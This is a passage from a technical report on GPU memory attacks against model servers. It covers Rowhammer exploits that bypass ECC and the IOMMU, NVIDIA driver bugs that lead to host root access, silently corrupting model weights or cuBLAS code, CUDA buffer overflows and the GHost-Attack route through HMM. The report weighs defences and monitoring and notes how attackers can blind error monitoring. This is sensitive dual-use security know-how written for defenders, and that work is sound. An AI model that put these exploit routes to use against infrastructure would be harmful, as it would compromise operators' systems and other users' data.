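With the IOMMU on, the GPU can reach only the memory regions that the driver has opened to it, which blocks the direct route used by GDDRHammer and GeForge. Operators can't assume the IOMMU is on. According to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), BIOS settings disable it by default, although NVIDIA, AMD and Microsoft all recommend enabling it.

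The IOMMU checks only the traffic between the GPU and the host, so it doesn't protect data inside the GPU. An attacker who controls the page tables can still reach other users' weights, requests and program code. GPUBreach also describes stealing encryption keys this way. The victim program used an NVIDIA cryptography library that kept each key in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, but the attack still recovered the full private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

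### How GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU

One region of host memory open to the GPU contains a queue of messages from the GPU's management hardware. The driver copies each message into a fixed-size buffer, using a length given in the message, but it didn't check that length against the buffer's size. The driver trusted the queue's contents because only NVIDIA's privileged hardware was supposed to write to it.

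Control of the page tables breaks that assumption, because the attacker's program can now also write to the queue. If the program writes a length that is too large, the driver copies past the end of the buffer and overwrites the pointers stored next to it. One of those pointers later determines where the driver writes, so the attacker can place a few bytes of its choice anywhere in the host kernel's memory. Lin and colleagues used this to change the recorded identity of their own process to root.

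The IOMMU worked correctly throughout. The GPU wrote only to a region it was allowed to write to, and the driver, running on the CPU, made the forbidden write. Gururaj Saileshwar, who worked on both GPUHammer and GPUBreach, attributes this step to "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

The team found dozens of places, including the queue, where the driver used unchecked values from the GPU. NVIDIA's programmers had written checks for some of the values in another shared buffer, but these run only in debugging versions of the driver, not in the version that customers install.

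To carry out the attack, the attacker must first learn where certain data sits in the host kernel's memory, which the paper assumes is possible through other known leaks. The attack also corrupts the message queue, so the GPU stops working until someone resets it. An operator might notice the failure, but the host keeps running and the attacker already has root access by then.

The driver bugs don't depend on Rowhammer or on a particular type of memory. The team confirmed the host attack on the laptop RTX 3080 and the L4 by simulating the bit flips they couldn't produce there. Any other flaw that gave an attacker the same control over a GPU's page tables could enable the same attack, including on cards whose memory resists Rowhammer.

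The exploit worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The team reported it to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice. That reply is about the memory fault, so it doesn't show whether NVIDIA has fixed the driver. Later versions may still be vulnerable, so operators running one can check NVIDIA's driver bulletins for an explicit fix.

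### Damaging a model without touching its weights

GPUBreach also used write access to all of GPU memory to disable one branch instruction in cuBLAS, which reduced five image classifiers to chance-level accuracy without changing any weights.

To find the right instruction, the team first spent 24 hours disabling randomly chosen branches from the 5,436 in the library code. In about 1,000 attempts, they found none that harmed every model. They then disabled whole sections of code at a time and narrowed the search to the sections that affected accuracy. This took fewer than 100 test runs and less than two hours.

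The search used only AlexNet, but the same change also broke VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. Unlike the weight attacks, this attack therefore doesn't need a separate search for each victim's model. An attacker can prepare it on another machine, knowing only which versions of cuBLAS and PyTorch (a common framework for running models) the victim uses. The experiment covered only image classifiers, so it doesn't show that changing one instruction can also break a language model.

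Restarting the server process should remove the damage because the driver would load a fresh copy of the library, but an attacker who still had access could repeat the change.

### Keeping page tables out of reach

When Hu and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA advised turning on ECC, which can repair a single flipped bit. ECC was off in the GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach experiments. Other defences would protect the page tables.

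The driver could keep page tables permanently apart from users' data, instead of letting them spill into the common pool. The gap between them would have to be based on the rows' physical arrangement, which differs from the order of their addresses. Hu and colleagues found that hammering could flip bits in rows up to 15 places away by address. GDDRHammer depends on this mismatch, because the driver never puts page tables and user data in the same 2 MB block, but rows on either side of a block boundary can still be neighbours on the chip. Placing page tables at random would also make it harder for an attacker to get one onto a cell known to be weak.

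Turning off unified memory, which moves data automatically between the CPU and GPU, would stop GPUBreach because the attack uses unified memory to control where page tables go. This would also break programs that depend on unified memory, and it might not stop the other attacks. GDDRHammer, for example, fills the page-table area by mapping many addresses to the same piece of memory. The GPUBreach paper reports that this method crashed the program before it had created enough page tables, so the method may work only on some drivers or configurations.

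Hardware could solve the problem closer to its source. A cryptographic code stored with each page-table entry would let the GPU reject an altered entry. Memory chips could also count the activations of every row and request extra time for refreshes when a count gets too high. The GDDR6 standard already includes a simpler command, called refresh management, that gives a busy bank extra time to refresh. The command only helps if the memory controller sends it, though, and researchers have found that CPUs with DDR5 memory, which has the same feature, don't send it.

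NVIDIA could protect the host by having the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted. The driver would copy each message to memory that the GPU can't reach, then check its lengths and indexes before using them. This would close GPUBreach's route to root access even on a card with vulnerable memory, but other users' data on the GPU would remain exposed.

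## Error-correcting memory and its limits

Error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to stored data so that memory hardware can repair flipped bits, or at least detect them. NVIDIA recommended it against Rowhammer in 2025, and it stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach. In August 2026, researchers published GPUThor, an attack that bypassed ECC on an RTX A6000. The attack crashed the GPU about once an hour and, under certain conditions, gave an ordinary program root access to the host.

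### How SECDED works

Memory hardware commonly uses a type of ECC called SECDED, short for "single error correction, double error detection". It corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. A small SECDED code, for example, protects four data bits with four check bits.

Suppose the data bits are 1011. The code puts them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit word and puts check bits in the other positions. The hardware sets each check bit so that a particular group of positions contains an even number of 1s:

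- Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 8 covers the whole word.

The stored word is 01100110. When the hardware reads it back, it counts the 1s in each group again. If the bit at position 5 has flipped, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the position to repair is 1 + 4 = 5. Check 8 also fails, which means an odd number of bits have flipped.

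| Flipped positions | Word read | Failed checks | What the hardware does | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 01100110 | None | Nothing | 1011 |
| 5 | 01101110 | 1, 4 and 8 | Flips position 5 back | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | 01101010 | 1 and 2 | Reports an uncorrectable error | No reliable data |
| 5, 6 and 8 | 01101011 | 1, 2 and 8 | Flips position 3 | 0101 |

With two flips, checks 1 and 2 fail but check 8 passes. This means an even number of bits flipped, so the hardware detects an error it can't repair. Adding a third flip makes check 8 fail too, and the result looks exactly like a single flip in position 3. The hardware flips that bit, which was correct, leaving the word with four wrong bits. The word then passes every check, and the memory returns 0101 instead of 1011. This is silent data corruption, the use of a wrong value without any error being reported.

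In this small code, every triple flip leads to a wrong repair. Longer codes catch some triple flips because the failed checks can point to a position that doesn't exist.

### What ECC costs and where it is on

On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by up to 10%, according to the GPUThor paper by Lin and colleagues. ECC stores 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. On a 48 GB card, the check bits take up 3 GB that could have held weights or KV cache.

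Some newer memory chips also have on-die ECC, which works inside the chip. It is enabled automatically on the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. An administrator can turn on or off the system-level ECC that protects the GDDR6 workstation cards. The GPUThor team found it off on the A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards they rented, and the cloud provider gave them no way to turn it on.

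### GPUThor with ECC off

Earlier GPU attacks read decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target, so they spent much of their time on decoys. GPUThor concentrates its reads on the rows next to the target.

This was difficult because GPUs tend to merge repeated reads of the same row, so the team had to find a way to keep them separate. They also found that Target Row Refresh, the memory chip's built-in defence, acts far less often than earlier researchers had assumed. Using both findings, they activated the rows next to the target up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

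The team hammered four memory banks on each of four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, with ECC off. In this table, the bits in each double or triple flip fell within the same 16 bytes of data, which the team believes is the block size NVIDIA's ECC uses.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips in four banks | Triple flips in four banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
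| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

The A5000 came close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that researchers have achieved on DDR4 host memory. The paper's headline figure, 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, compares this A5000 with GPUHammer's A6000. On the A6000 alone, the figure is about 7,200 times as many as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer. Cards of the same model vary a lot, so part of these increases could be due to the particular cards tested.

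These 387 double flips and two triple flips are errors that ECC could not have repaired. They are mostly what chance would produce at such high flip rates. A bank on the A6000 holds 128 MB, or about 8.4 million blocks of 16 bytes, and GPUThor flipped an average of 14,311 bits per bank. If the flips landed at random, the expected number of double flips in each bank would be

14,311² ÷ (2 × 8.4 million) ≈ 12

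That makes about 49 in four banks, close to the 53 the team counted. Double flips scale with the square of the number of flips, so they become rare much faster than single flips as the flip rate falls. At GDDRHammer's rate of about 95 flips per bank, the same calculation gives about 0.2 double flips on the whole card. This explains why turning on ECC protected well against the earlier attacks.

### GPUThor with ECC on

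The team could test ECC only on the A6000, which they owned. Across four banks, they caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption.

Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. A day of hammering produced 23.5 of these errors per bank on average, or about one an hour. From this rate and an earlier estimate that a cloud machine takes 0.3 hours to recover, Lin and colleagues calculated a loss of about 5.5 hours of service a day. They estimate that the A5000 would crash every 20 minutes, but they couldn't test this.

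The silent corruption happened the same way as in the small code above. Three bits flipped in one block, and the hardware decoded them as a single flip and changed a fourth bit while trying to correct it. The program kept running on the wrong data, and the GPU recorded a corrected error.

Some press reports confuse GPUThor's results with ECC on and ECC off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* and TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) both present the double and triple flips from the ECC-off tests as results with ECC on. The Next Web also claims that GPUThor gained root access on all four cards with ECC on, although only the A6000 was tested that way. Both articles and CyberInsider (2026) give a rate of one GPU reset every two hours, about half the rate in the paper.

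### NVIDIA's code is still unknown

NVIDIA doesn't publish its ECC scheme, so the team had to infer it from the errors. Every uncorrectable error involved at least two flips within 32 bytes, but the hardware sometimes repaired two flips in the same 32 bytes at once. The team concluded that NVIDIA splits each 32 bytes into two halves of 128 data bits and protects each half with an 8-bit SECDED code.

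That can't be strictly right, because SECDED for 128 data bits needs nine check bits. With eight check bits, the failed checks can form 256 patterns. SECDED has to reserve half of these for an even number of flips, which leaves 128 for single flips. But a single flip could occur in any of 136 positions, counting the check bits, so either some positions would share a pattern or some double flips would look like single ones. A ninth check bit raises the number of patterns for single flips to 256, which is enough for the 137 positions.

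The hardware's response to uncorrectable errors is another reason for doubt. With the small code, the hardware leaves the data unchanged when it detects two flips. NVIDIA's hardware often changed more bits, leaving 2 to 13 wrong bits per uncorrectable error, about five on average.

NVIDIA may be using all 16 check bits together to protect the full 32 bytes, or it may be using a code that misses some double flips. If the code misses some, an attacker could corrupt data silently with two flips instead of three. The GPUThor results don't show which is true, so operators shouldn't assume that the hardware detects every double flip.

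### Root access with ECC on

GPUBreach gains control of GPU memory by corrupting a page-table entry, then uses that control to attack the host. With ECC off on the A6000, the attack took 1.1 minutes, including preparation, when it used GPUThor's hammering, compared with 21.9 hours when it used GPUHammer's.

With ECC on, preparation took about four days and the attack took less than two minutes. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the affected row at the next reset, so an attacker who causes one while searching may lose the weak cells they have just found. The team located suitable combinations of weak cells without causing uncorrectable errors. ECC still slows an attacker down a great deal, but someone who rents a machine by the month has enough time to prepare the attack.

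Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 changed the part of a page-table entry that the attack needs, and so did the silent corruption. The two kinds of error give different access to the host:

| Error used | Time available | Host access with the IOMMU off | Host access with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrectable error | About 10 milliseconds | Yes, root | Not shown |
| Silent corruption | No limit, since the program keeps running | Yes, root | Yes, root, with the GPUBreach method |

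An attacker can exploit an uncorrectable error because NVIDIA's driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the GPU's programs, which can still use the corrupted page table until then. With the IOMMU off, the attacker needs less than a millisecond to make its own process root by changing the process's recorded identity in host memory, and the process remains root after the GPU crashes. With the IOMMU on, the attacker would have to exploit NVIDIA's driver as GPUBreach did, which is hard to do in 10 milliseconds.

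The silent corruption allows the full GPUBreach attack. However, the team found only one such corruption, on one card, which is too few to estimate how many an attacker would find on another A6000. The attack also depends on the driver bugs that GPUBreach exploited.

Both routes assume a single-tenant machine, where the attacker is the only user of the GPU. With other users, memory allocation would be too unpredictable for the attacker to tell where a corrupted page-table entry will point. As in GPUBreach, the attacker also needs to know where certain data sits in the host kernel's memory.

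In a more sceptical account from September 2026, the security company Kaspersky wrote that the team hadn't managed to run arbitrary code. But the paper reports root access on the A6000 with ECC on, which would let an attacker run any program on the host.

ECC gives better protection against an attacker who wants to change one particular weight directly, which is far less practical than corrupting a page table. If the rest of the A6000 had silent corruptions at the same rate as the four tested banks, the whole GPU would have about 96. A 2 MB page has 131,072 blocks of 16 bytes, so the expected number of pages with a silent corruption at a given block's position would be about 0.0007. The attacker also couldn't choose which bits in the block changed.

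### Which other cards are at risk

Lin and colleagues tested 1 GB of memory on several other cards and found no flips. The cards included the A30 (HBM2), the GeForce RTX 4090 (GDDR6X), and newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4, the L40 and the Ada-generation workstation cards.

The paper's appendix lists two Ampere cards with GDDR6 that had no bit flips, the A10 server card and a laptop RTX 3080, although its discussion says that every such card tested was vulnerable. An operator therefore can't judge the risk from the GPU generation and memory type alone. As with the earlier attacks, finding no flips doesn't prove that a card is safe.

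The paper also argues that privilege escalation would still work on the A100, a server card with HBM. The team infers this from the card's ECC, which they believe has the same weakness to triple flips. They reported no flips on an A100, and an attacker would first have to produce three in the same block.

### NVIDIA's two notices

NVIDIA published its first Rowhammer notice on 9 July 2025, in response to GPUHammer. *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a summary on a mailing list of Israel's inter-university computing centre (IUCC), quotes NVIDIA as saying that system-level ECC "was not enabled" on the A6000 in that attack. NVIDIA told customers to make sure system-level ECC was on for workstation and data-centre cards from the Volta to the Blackwell generation. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* describes this advice as a precaution.

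The GPUThor team informed NVIDIA of the new attack on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA published a second notice that August. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarized the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends system-level ECC, but no longer as a complete defence. It also tells operators to:

- turn on the IOMMU and check that it is working
- watch for memory errors, unexpected GPU resets and row replacements
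- review which users share a GPU
- use data-centre products where they need higher assurance.

NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. The results support this for uncorrectable errors, which were all but one of the errors found. The silent corruption is the exception, at least until NVIDIA fixes the driver bugs. There is also some support for the advice to use data-centre products, although the A30 is the only HBM card in the paper's list of tests.

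OSG adds that a driver update alone can't fully solve the problem, because the fault is in the memory hardware. It advises its members to start with shared systems, GDDR6 cards and machines where users can run any GPU program.

The team planned to release the attack code on 15 November 2026. The release would let operators test their own cards, but it would also spare attackers most of the research. As of 28 August, the consulting firm Ankura (2026) knew of no reports that anyone was using GPUThor in real attacks.

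### Watching the error counts

With ECC on, the GPU counts the errors it corrects, including those caused by Rowhammer, and the driver logs the location of each uncorrectable error. An administrator can read the counts with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, and investigate a sudden rise. Hammering hard enough to cause double flips also produces many single flips, so an attacker who searches for days on a monitored card runs a real risk of discovery.

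The corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. Silent corruption is even harder to spot because it is counted as a corrected error, and nothing distinguishes that entry from a successful repair. The Next Web's statement that such corruption leaves no trace is therefore not quite true. With ECC off, the GPU can't use check bits to detect flips, so a low error count doesn't show that the memory is intact.

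Ordinary users can read the corrected-error count too, which helps an attacker find weak cells. Hiding the count wouldn't fully solve this. Lin and colleagues found that a GPU program takes measurably longer when the hardware corrects an error, so an attacker could use the delay instead.

Attackers may also be able to disable error monitoring. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter collects data, including errors, from a machine's GPUs and publishes it for other monitoring systems. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that outsiders could crash the exporter without logging in by sending it many requests at once. The security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed the exporter to the internet, and about a quarter of them also exposed the debugging pages that made the crash possible. A crash could hide the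 signs of an attack on GPU memory, though the flaw doesn't change that memory itself, so operators have reason to treat missing error data as a warning.

### Replacing rows and containing errors

Many memory errors come from worn or faulty cells rather than attacks, and NVIDIA's repair features are suited to these errors. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU permanently replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. Each bank has eight spare rows. The GPU reports that row replacement has failed after a ninth uncorrectable error in the same bank or 512 errors across the whole card. The owner can then ask NVIDIA for a replacement card.

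GPUThor used up the spare rows in one bank of the A6000 within 18 hours. The weak cells then stayed in use even after a reset, which made them easier to exploit. A dishonest owner could also use the attack to get a replacement card under warranty. Some Blackwell GPUs can replace a larger section of memory when row replacement keeps failing, but Lin and colleagues expect this only to slow the attack.

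The A100 and later server GPUs also have error containment, which stops only the program affected by an uncorrectable error. Other users' programs can keep running, so a co-tenant would find it harder to take down the whole GPU. The four vulnerable workstation cards don't have it. Error containment can't help with silent corruption, because the hardware doesn't detect the error.

### Stronger hardware

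A stronger standard code can correct two flips in 128 data bits and detect three, but it needs 17 check bits, which would take up about 13% extra memory, roughly twice the current amount. It could have repaired all 387 double flips in the ECC-off tests and detected both triple flips. Chipkill, a type of ECC used in servers, can correct more errors, including the failure of an entire memory chip.

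HBM3 and GDDR7 support on-die ECC, which corrects some bit flips inside the chip, so fewer errors reach the rest of the system. But this protection is limited. Researchers have already used multiple flips to defeat on-die ECC in DDR5 host memory.

Refresh management and per-row activation counting are meant to prevent bit flips rather than correct them. Lin and colleagues suggest that refresh management in some GDDR6X chips may help explain why they found no flips there. Both defences exist for host memory, but Lin and colleagues note that the effects on GPU speed, bandwidth and storage remain unexplored.

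## Out-of-bounds writes in GPU code

Unlike Rowhammer, which depends on weak memory cells, an out-of-bounds write needs only a mistake in a GPU kernel, such as a loop that copies more data than the destination buffer can hold. ECC doesn't help, because the memory hardware handles the write like any other and stores correct check bits for the wrong value. Researchers have used such writes to change a model's weights, run their own code on the GPU and take over the program on the host. In the two most recent demonstrations on model servers, though, the researchers had planted the bug themselves.

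### Global, local and shared memory

CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, offers several kinds of memory. Global memory holds the large buffers, such as the weights, the inputs and the KV cache. The host program allocates these buffers, every thread can use them, and they keep their contents until the host frees them.

Local memory is private to one thread. It holds the thread's stack, which contains variables that don't fit in the fast registers and sometimes the address the thread returns to after a function call. Local memory is in the same memory chips as global memory. Shared memory is a small, fast area on the GPU chip itself that threads in a group called a thread block use to exchange data.

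CUDA is based on C and C++, which let a program write to any address it calculates. Kissner (2019), in *Hacking Neural Networks*, points out that neither the copy from host to GPU nor the code on the GPU checks the bounds of a buffer by default, so programmers have to add those checks themselves.

The GPU's memory management unit checks only whether the page table has a valid entry for the address. It works in whole pages, often 2 MB each, and has no record of where one buffer ends and the next begins. A write past the end of a buffer therefore causes a fault only if it reaches an address with no valid mapping. If it lands in another live buffer, the program keeps running.

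### An image that overwrites the weights

Kissner describes a vision program that keeps an image and a model side by side in global memory. One GPU kernel prepares the image and another classifies it. Suppose the image buffer has room for 224 × 224 pixels, with three four-byte colour values each, and the model's first layer has 9,408 four-byte weights.

| Position in memory (bytes) | Contents |
|---|---|
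| 0 to 602,111 | Image |
| 602,112 to 639,743 | Weights of the first layer |
| 639,744 onwards | Weights of the next layer |

A user now sends an image that is 240 pixels wide instead of 224, and the first kernel doesn't check the width. It writes

224 × 240 × 3 × 4 = 645,120 bytes

which is 43,008 bytes too many. The excess replaces every weight in the first layer, and 1,344 weights in the next, with colour values from the image. The second kernel then uses those values as weights for this image and for every later one, until someone reloads the model.

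Machine-learning frameworks make out-of-bounds writes more likely to corrupt data silently. Requesting memory from the driver is slow, so frameworks such as PyTorch usually request large chunks and divide them among many tensors, the arrays that hold a model's data. Neighbouring tensors in a chunk have no unmapped gap between them, so a write past the end of one can corrupt the next without causing a fault. A tool that checks writes only against the driver's allocations would also miss the error, because the write stays inside one large allocation.

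Pooling also makes the damage harder to predict. The framework reuses the space of tensors it no longer needs, so the data stored after an input buffer can depend on earlier requests. A server usually loads its weights before it handles any requests, so the weights may sit apart from the temporary buffers. If they do, an overflow is more likely to hit another request's intermediate results than the weights.

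### Writes that cross into other threads' memory

Guo and colleagues studied how far an overflow can reach. They did their main analysis on a GeForce RTX 3080 with address randomisation (ASLR) turned off, which made the memory layout easier to study. ASLR places a program's code and data at different addresses each time it runs, so that an attacker can't predict them.

Researchers have found that each piece of a GPU's local memory has two addresses. The first is private. All threads use the same address, but the GPU sends each one to its own data. The second is mapped through the page table in the ordinary way and leads every thread to the same data, so a thread that writes to it can change another thread's local memory.

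How far an overflow can reach also depends on the instruction that performs the write. NVIDIA GPUs have instructions specific to each kind of memory and general ones that work with all of them.

| Buffer that overflows | Reach with special instructions | Reach with general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All global memory, and the local memory of any thread in the running kernel | The same, plus the thread block's shared memory |
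| Local | The thread's own local memory | Global memory, the local memory of any thread in the kernel, and the block's shared memory |
| Shared | The block's shared memory | Global memory, the local memory of any thread in the kernel, and the block's shared memory |

The compiler tended to use the special instructions for local memory, even in debugging mode, so most overflows there should stay within one thread. Global buffers are the bigger concern because their overflows can reach other threads whichever type of instruction is used.

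These out-of-bounds writes can't reach another program's GPU memory, because each program has its own page table. Separate page tables don't protect a server's customers from one another, though, because the server handles all their requests in the same program and with the same weights.

### From a stray write to control of the GPU program

When a function finishes, the thread continues at a return address. An attacker who can overwrite that address decides which instructions the thread runs next. Guo and colleagues found that return addresses are on the GPU stack, close to the function's local variables, and that an overflow could change these addresses.

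Not every function is exposed in this way. The compiler often keeps the return address in a register and saves it to the stack only when it has to, such as when a function calls itself or has too many local variables. NVIDIA's highly optimised cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries almost never save it to the stack.

The GPU doesn't separate code from data, so an attacker who controls a return address can make threads execute data in global or local memory. Data in shared memory wouldn't run as code.

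NVIDIA could make code pages read-only more easily than it could stop the GPU from executing data as code. When the team set the read-only bit on a page themselves, the GPU blocked all writes to that page, so a driver update could protect code pages. Stopping the GPU from executing data would need a new bit in the page-table format.

An attacker could still reuse existing code through return-oriented programming, which chains together short pieces of code that each end with a return instruction. Guo and colleagues found 52 usable pieces in the part of NVIDIA's driver library that every CUDA program loads, seven of which could corrupt memory. These weren't enough to perform arbitrary computation. However, the library always loads at the same address, even with full address randomisation.

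### A classifier reduced to guessing

To test these attacks on a model server, Guo and colleagues used an A100 accessed from a virtual machine through NVIDIA's vGPU software. They left address randomisation on, but it has no effect under vGPU. They found no suitable bug in existing frameworks, so they added a matrix multiplication function that copied part of its input into a fixed-size local array without checking the length. A remote user could overflow the array by sending an unusually large input. The attacker also had to know where the weights were in memory.

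One version of the attack ran injected code that replaced weights with a large value. The other reused a piece of NVIDIA's library code and couldn't choose the value it wrote, which happened to be small. Both changed only the first layer. The table shows accuracy after each attack:

| Model | Before | Injected code, 10% of weights | Reused code, 10% of weights | Reused code, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
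| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 10.0% | 87.1% | 10.8% |
| VGG-19 | 83.6% | 13.5% | 74.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.0% | 58.2% | 84.9% | 65.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 93.6% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 88.5% |

Random guessing would score 10% for the first two models, which choose among ten categories, and 0.1% for the others. ResNet-18 and VGG-19 fell to chance once the reused code had overwritten the whole layer. The paper says this code left accuracy largely unaffected, which is true of the smaller changes.

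The team also attacked three small language models from the Flan-T5 family. They report that injected code reduced the models to guessing on MMLU, but they don't give the scores. Reused code lowered the largest model's score from 42% to 35%. The smallest model scored 29.5% before the attacks, barely above chance, so its accuracy could not fall much.

Like GPUBreach, injected code could also make the small, exact changes needed to plant a false answer, but Guo and colleagues didn't try this.

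### Older studies and newer GPUs

Earlier researchers had been more doubtful about such attacks. In *Buffer overflow vulnerabilities in CUDA*, Miele (2015) managed to make threads on a GTX Titan Black run a function they should never have reached. He did this by overflowing a buffer to overwrite function pointers, which hold the addresses of functions the program will call. However, he couldn't run injected code, and he thought overwriting return addresses was infeasible because the GPU seemed to keep them in an unknown place. Di, Sun and Chen reached similar conclusions on a GTX 750 Ti in 2016.

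The 2021 "Mind control attack", by Park and colleagues, corrupted GPU memory to reduce the predictions of models in three frameworks (TensorFlow, CNTK and Caffe) to random guessing. Guo and colleagues credit the team with the first attack of this type on deep learning frameworks and with discovering that code pages were writable. The team used a GTX 950 and a GTX 1050, and still believed that attackers could not reach return addresses.

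All of these cards are older than Volta, the 2017 generation in which NVIDIA introduced a new instruction format. The earlier conclusions about return addresses may therefore have been right for the hardware of the time, but it would be a mistake to rely on them for a modern server.

Guo and colleagues repeated their tests on five GPUs, from the V100 to the RTX 4090, with drivers released between July 2021 and March 2024, and found the same weaknesses on all of them. In a later experiment with an RTX 4060 and driver version 570, described below, the GPU still ran injected data as code. *WarpGuard* (2026), which proposes monitoring the order in which GPU programs run their instructions, treats overwritten return addresses as a current threat. It points out that checking GPU code before launch can't detect this attack, since the attack doesn't change the code.

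These tests don't cover Hopper or Blackwell, the generations used in many newer data centres. They provide no evidence that NVIDIA has separated code from data, but some details of the attacks may not carry over.

### From the GPU into the host program

Until recently, an overflow in a GPU kernel could damage only GPU memory. A Linux feature called Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) changes this by letting a GPU kernel use its host program's ordinary memory directly, so programmers no longer have to copy data back and forth. *GHost in the Shell* (Roh, Choi and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) shows that an attacker can use HMM to take over the host program.

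When a GPU kernel requests an address that isn't in GPU memory, the GPU reports a page fault to the driver. If the address belongs to the host program, the driver moves that block of memory to the GPU and lets the kernel continue. It doesn't check whether the programmer meant to share the data. The IOMMU wouldn't block the transfer, because the driver approves it.

The attack, called GHost-Attack, has three stages:

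1. The attacker takes control of a GPU kernel, either through a memory bug or by supplying the kernel.
2. The kernel finds out where the host program's code and data are. Address randomisation should hide this, but NVIDIA's CUDA library places one region at a fixed address, and that region leads to a record of the program's memory layout.
3. The kernel overwrites a return address or function pointer in host memory, and the CPU then jumps to code of the attacker's choice.

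Roh and colleagues tested the attack on PyTorch with an RTX 4060. They added a GPU kernel with a buffer overflow similar to a known PyTorch vulnerability, and used the overflow to run commands on the host. They also attacked Chrome, but had to build the malicious kernel into the browser because web pages can't currently run CUDA kernels.

GHost-Attack gives the attacker the rights of the host program, not root access. GPUBreach gives the attacker more access, but GHost-Attack doesn't need Rowhammer or control of the page tables. In vLLM, the worker process would be the first target because it runs the GPU kernels. An attacker there could tamper with the work done for every customer whose requests the process handles, or look for a driver bug that would give them root access.

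HMM is on by default in NVIDIA's open-source driver from version 535, with CUDA 12.2 or later and a recent Linux version, so programs that never use the feature are also exposed.

### Restricting the GPU to shared data

Roh and colleagues propose SHELL, a defence that lets the GPU access only the host data meant to be shared with it. A modified compiler traces which data the host program passes to GPU kernels and places that data in separate areas of memory. The program gives the driver a list of these areas, and the driver refuses any page fault for an address outside them.

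Private and shared data need separate areas because the driver moves host memory in 64 KB blocks. If both were in the same block, a legitimate request for the shared data would also expose the private data.

SHELL blocked both the PyTorch and Chrome attacks. It made the driver's handling of page faults 12.1% slower, from 97 to 109 microseconds, but an application that processes climate data took only about 1% longer, 3.14 seconds instead of 3.11. This was the only full application in the performance tests, so the slowdown for a busy model server is still unknown.

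Operators would also need to install a modified driver and recompile their host programs. Even then, SHELL protects only the host, so an attacker could still take control of the GPU kernel and change the weights in GPU memory.

Turning HMM off is simpler and blocks the same route. Programmers would have to mark shared data explicitly in programs that depend on HMM, but a server that doesn't use it should lose nothing. Randomising the address of NVIDIA's fixed region would give weaker protection, since programs that use HMM also pass host addresses directly to GPU kernels.

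The team reported the attack to NVIDIA on 2 June 2025. Their paper doesn't mention a fix.

### How likely is the first bug?

GPU programs, including AI frameworks, do contain out-of-bounds writes. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 13 buffer overflows in seven of 175 common GPU programs. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used automated tests to look for memory errors in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle on an H100, and found 13 new bugs. Four were out-of-bounds writes to global memory, all in PyTorch 2.3.1, an older version. Three of these four caused no visible error. PyTorch's developers confirmed all four.

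Frameworks often check tensor shapes before launching a GPU kernel, which stops many simple overflows. But a shape can pass these checks and still cause an error in a later calculation. In one of the PyTorch bugs, PyTorch stored a large element count as a 32-bit number, which would reduce a count of 4,294,968,296, for example, to 1,000. PyTorch accepted the original settings as valid, then launched a kernel that wrote outside its buffer.

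Extreme settings triggered this bug, including a stride (the spacing between positions in an image operation) of 200. An ordinary user couldn't normally choose these settings, because the model's developer sets them and the user controls only the input. The four faulty operations were types of convolution, pooling and padding, which are common in image models but rare in language models.

The same kind of integer overflow can occur in large language models. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so if a model stores 5,120 numbers per token, an index into them would exceed that limit at around 420,000 tokens. Some models accept prompts of that length, although serving engines usually process them in smaller pieces.

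An attacker also needs some control over what the faulty kernel writes. A user who submits images or audio has fairly direct control over the numbers in a buffer. A text prompt is converted to token numbers and then passes through the model's calculations, so placing exact values or working code in memory would be harder. Accidental corruption is a realistic risk for any server, but a remote takeover of a text-only language model through a GPU bug seems unlikely on present evidence.

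The risk is higher for services that accept customers' own models, because the customer can choose settings such as the stride. If a service runs customers' GPU kernels inside its own host process with HMM on, GHost-Attack doesn't need a bug in a GPU kernel.

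## Protections for GPU code and for shared GPUs

GPUs already keep one program out of another's memory, but they do little to stop a program from corrupting its own. Testing tools find some of these errors before a server goes live, and other tools block them while it runs. All of them miss some errors, and the designs with the lowest reported slowdowns need hardware that no one sells yet.

### What separates users on a shared GPU

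NVIDIA offers three ways to share a GPU. On current cards, all three give each program its own page table, but they differ in how much hardware users share.

| Sharing mode | How it divides the GPU | What users still share |
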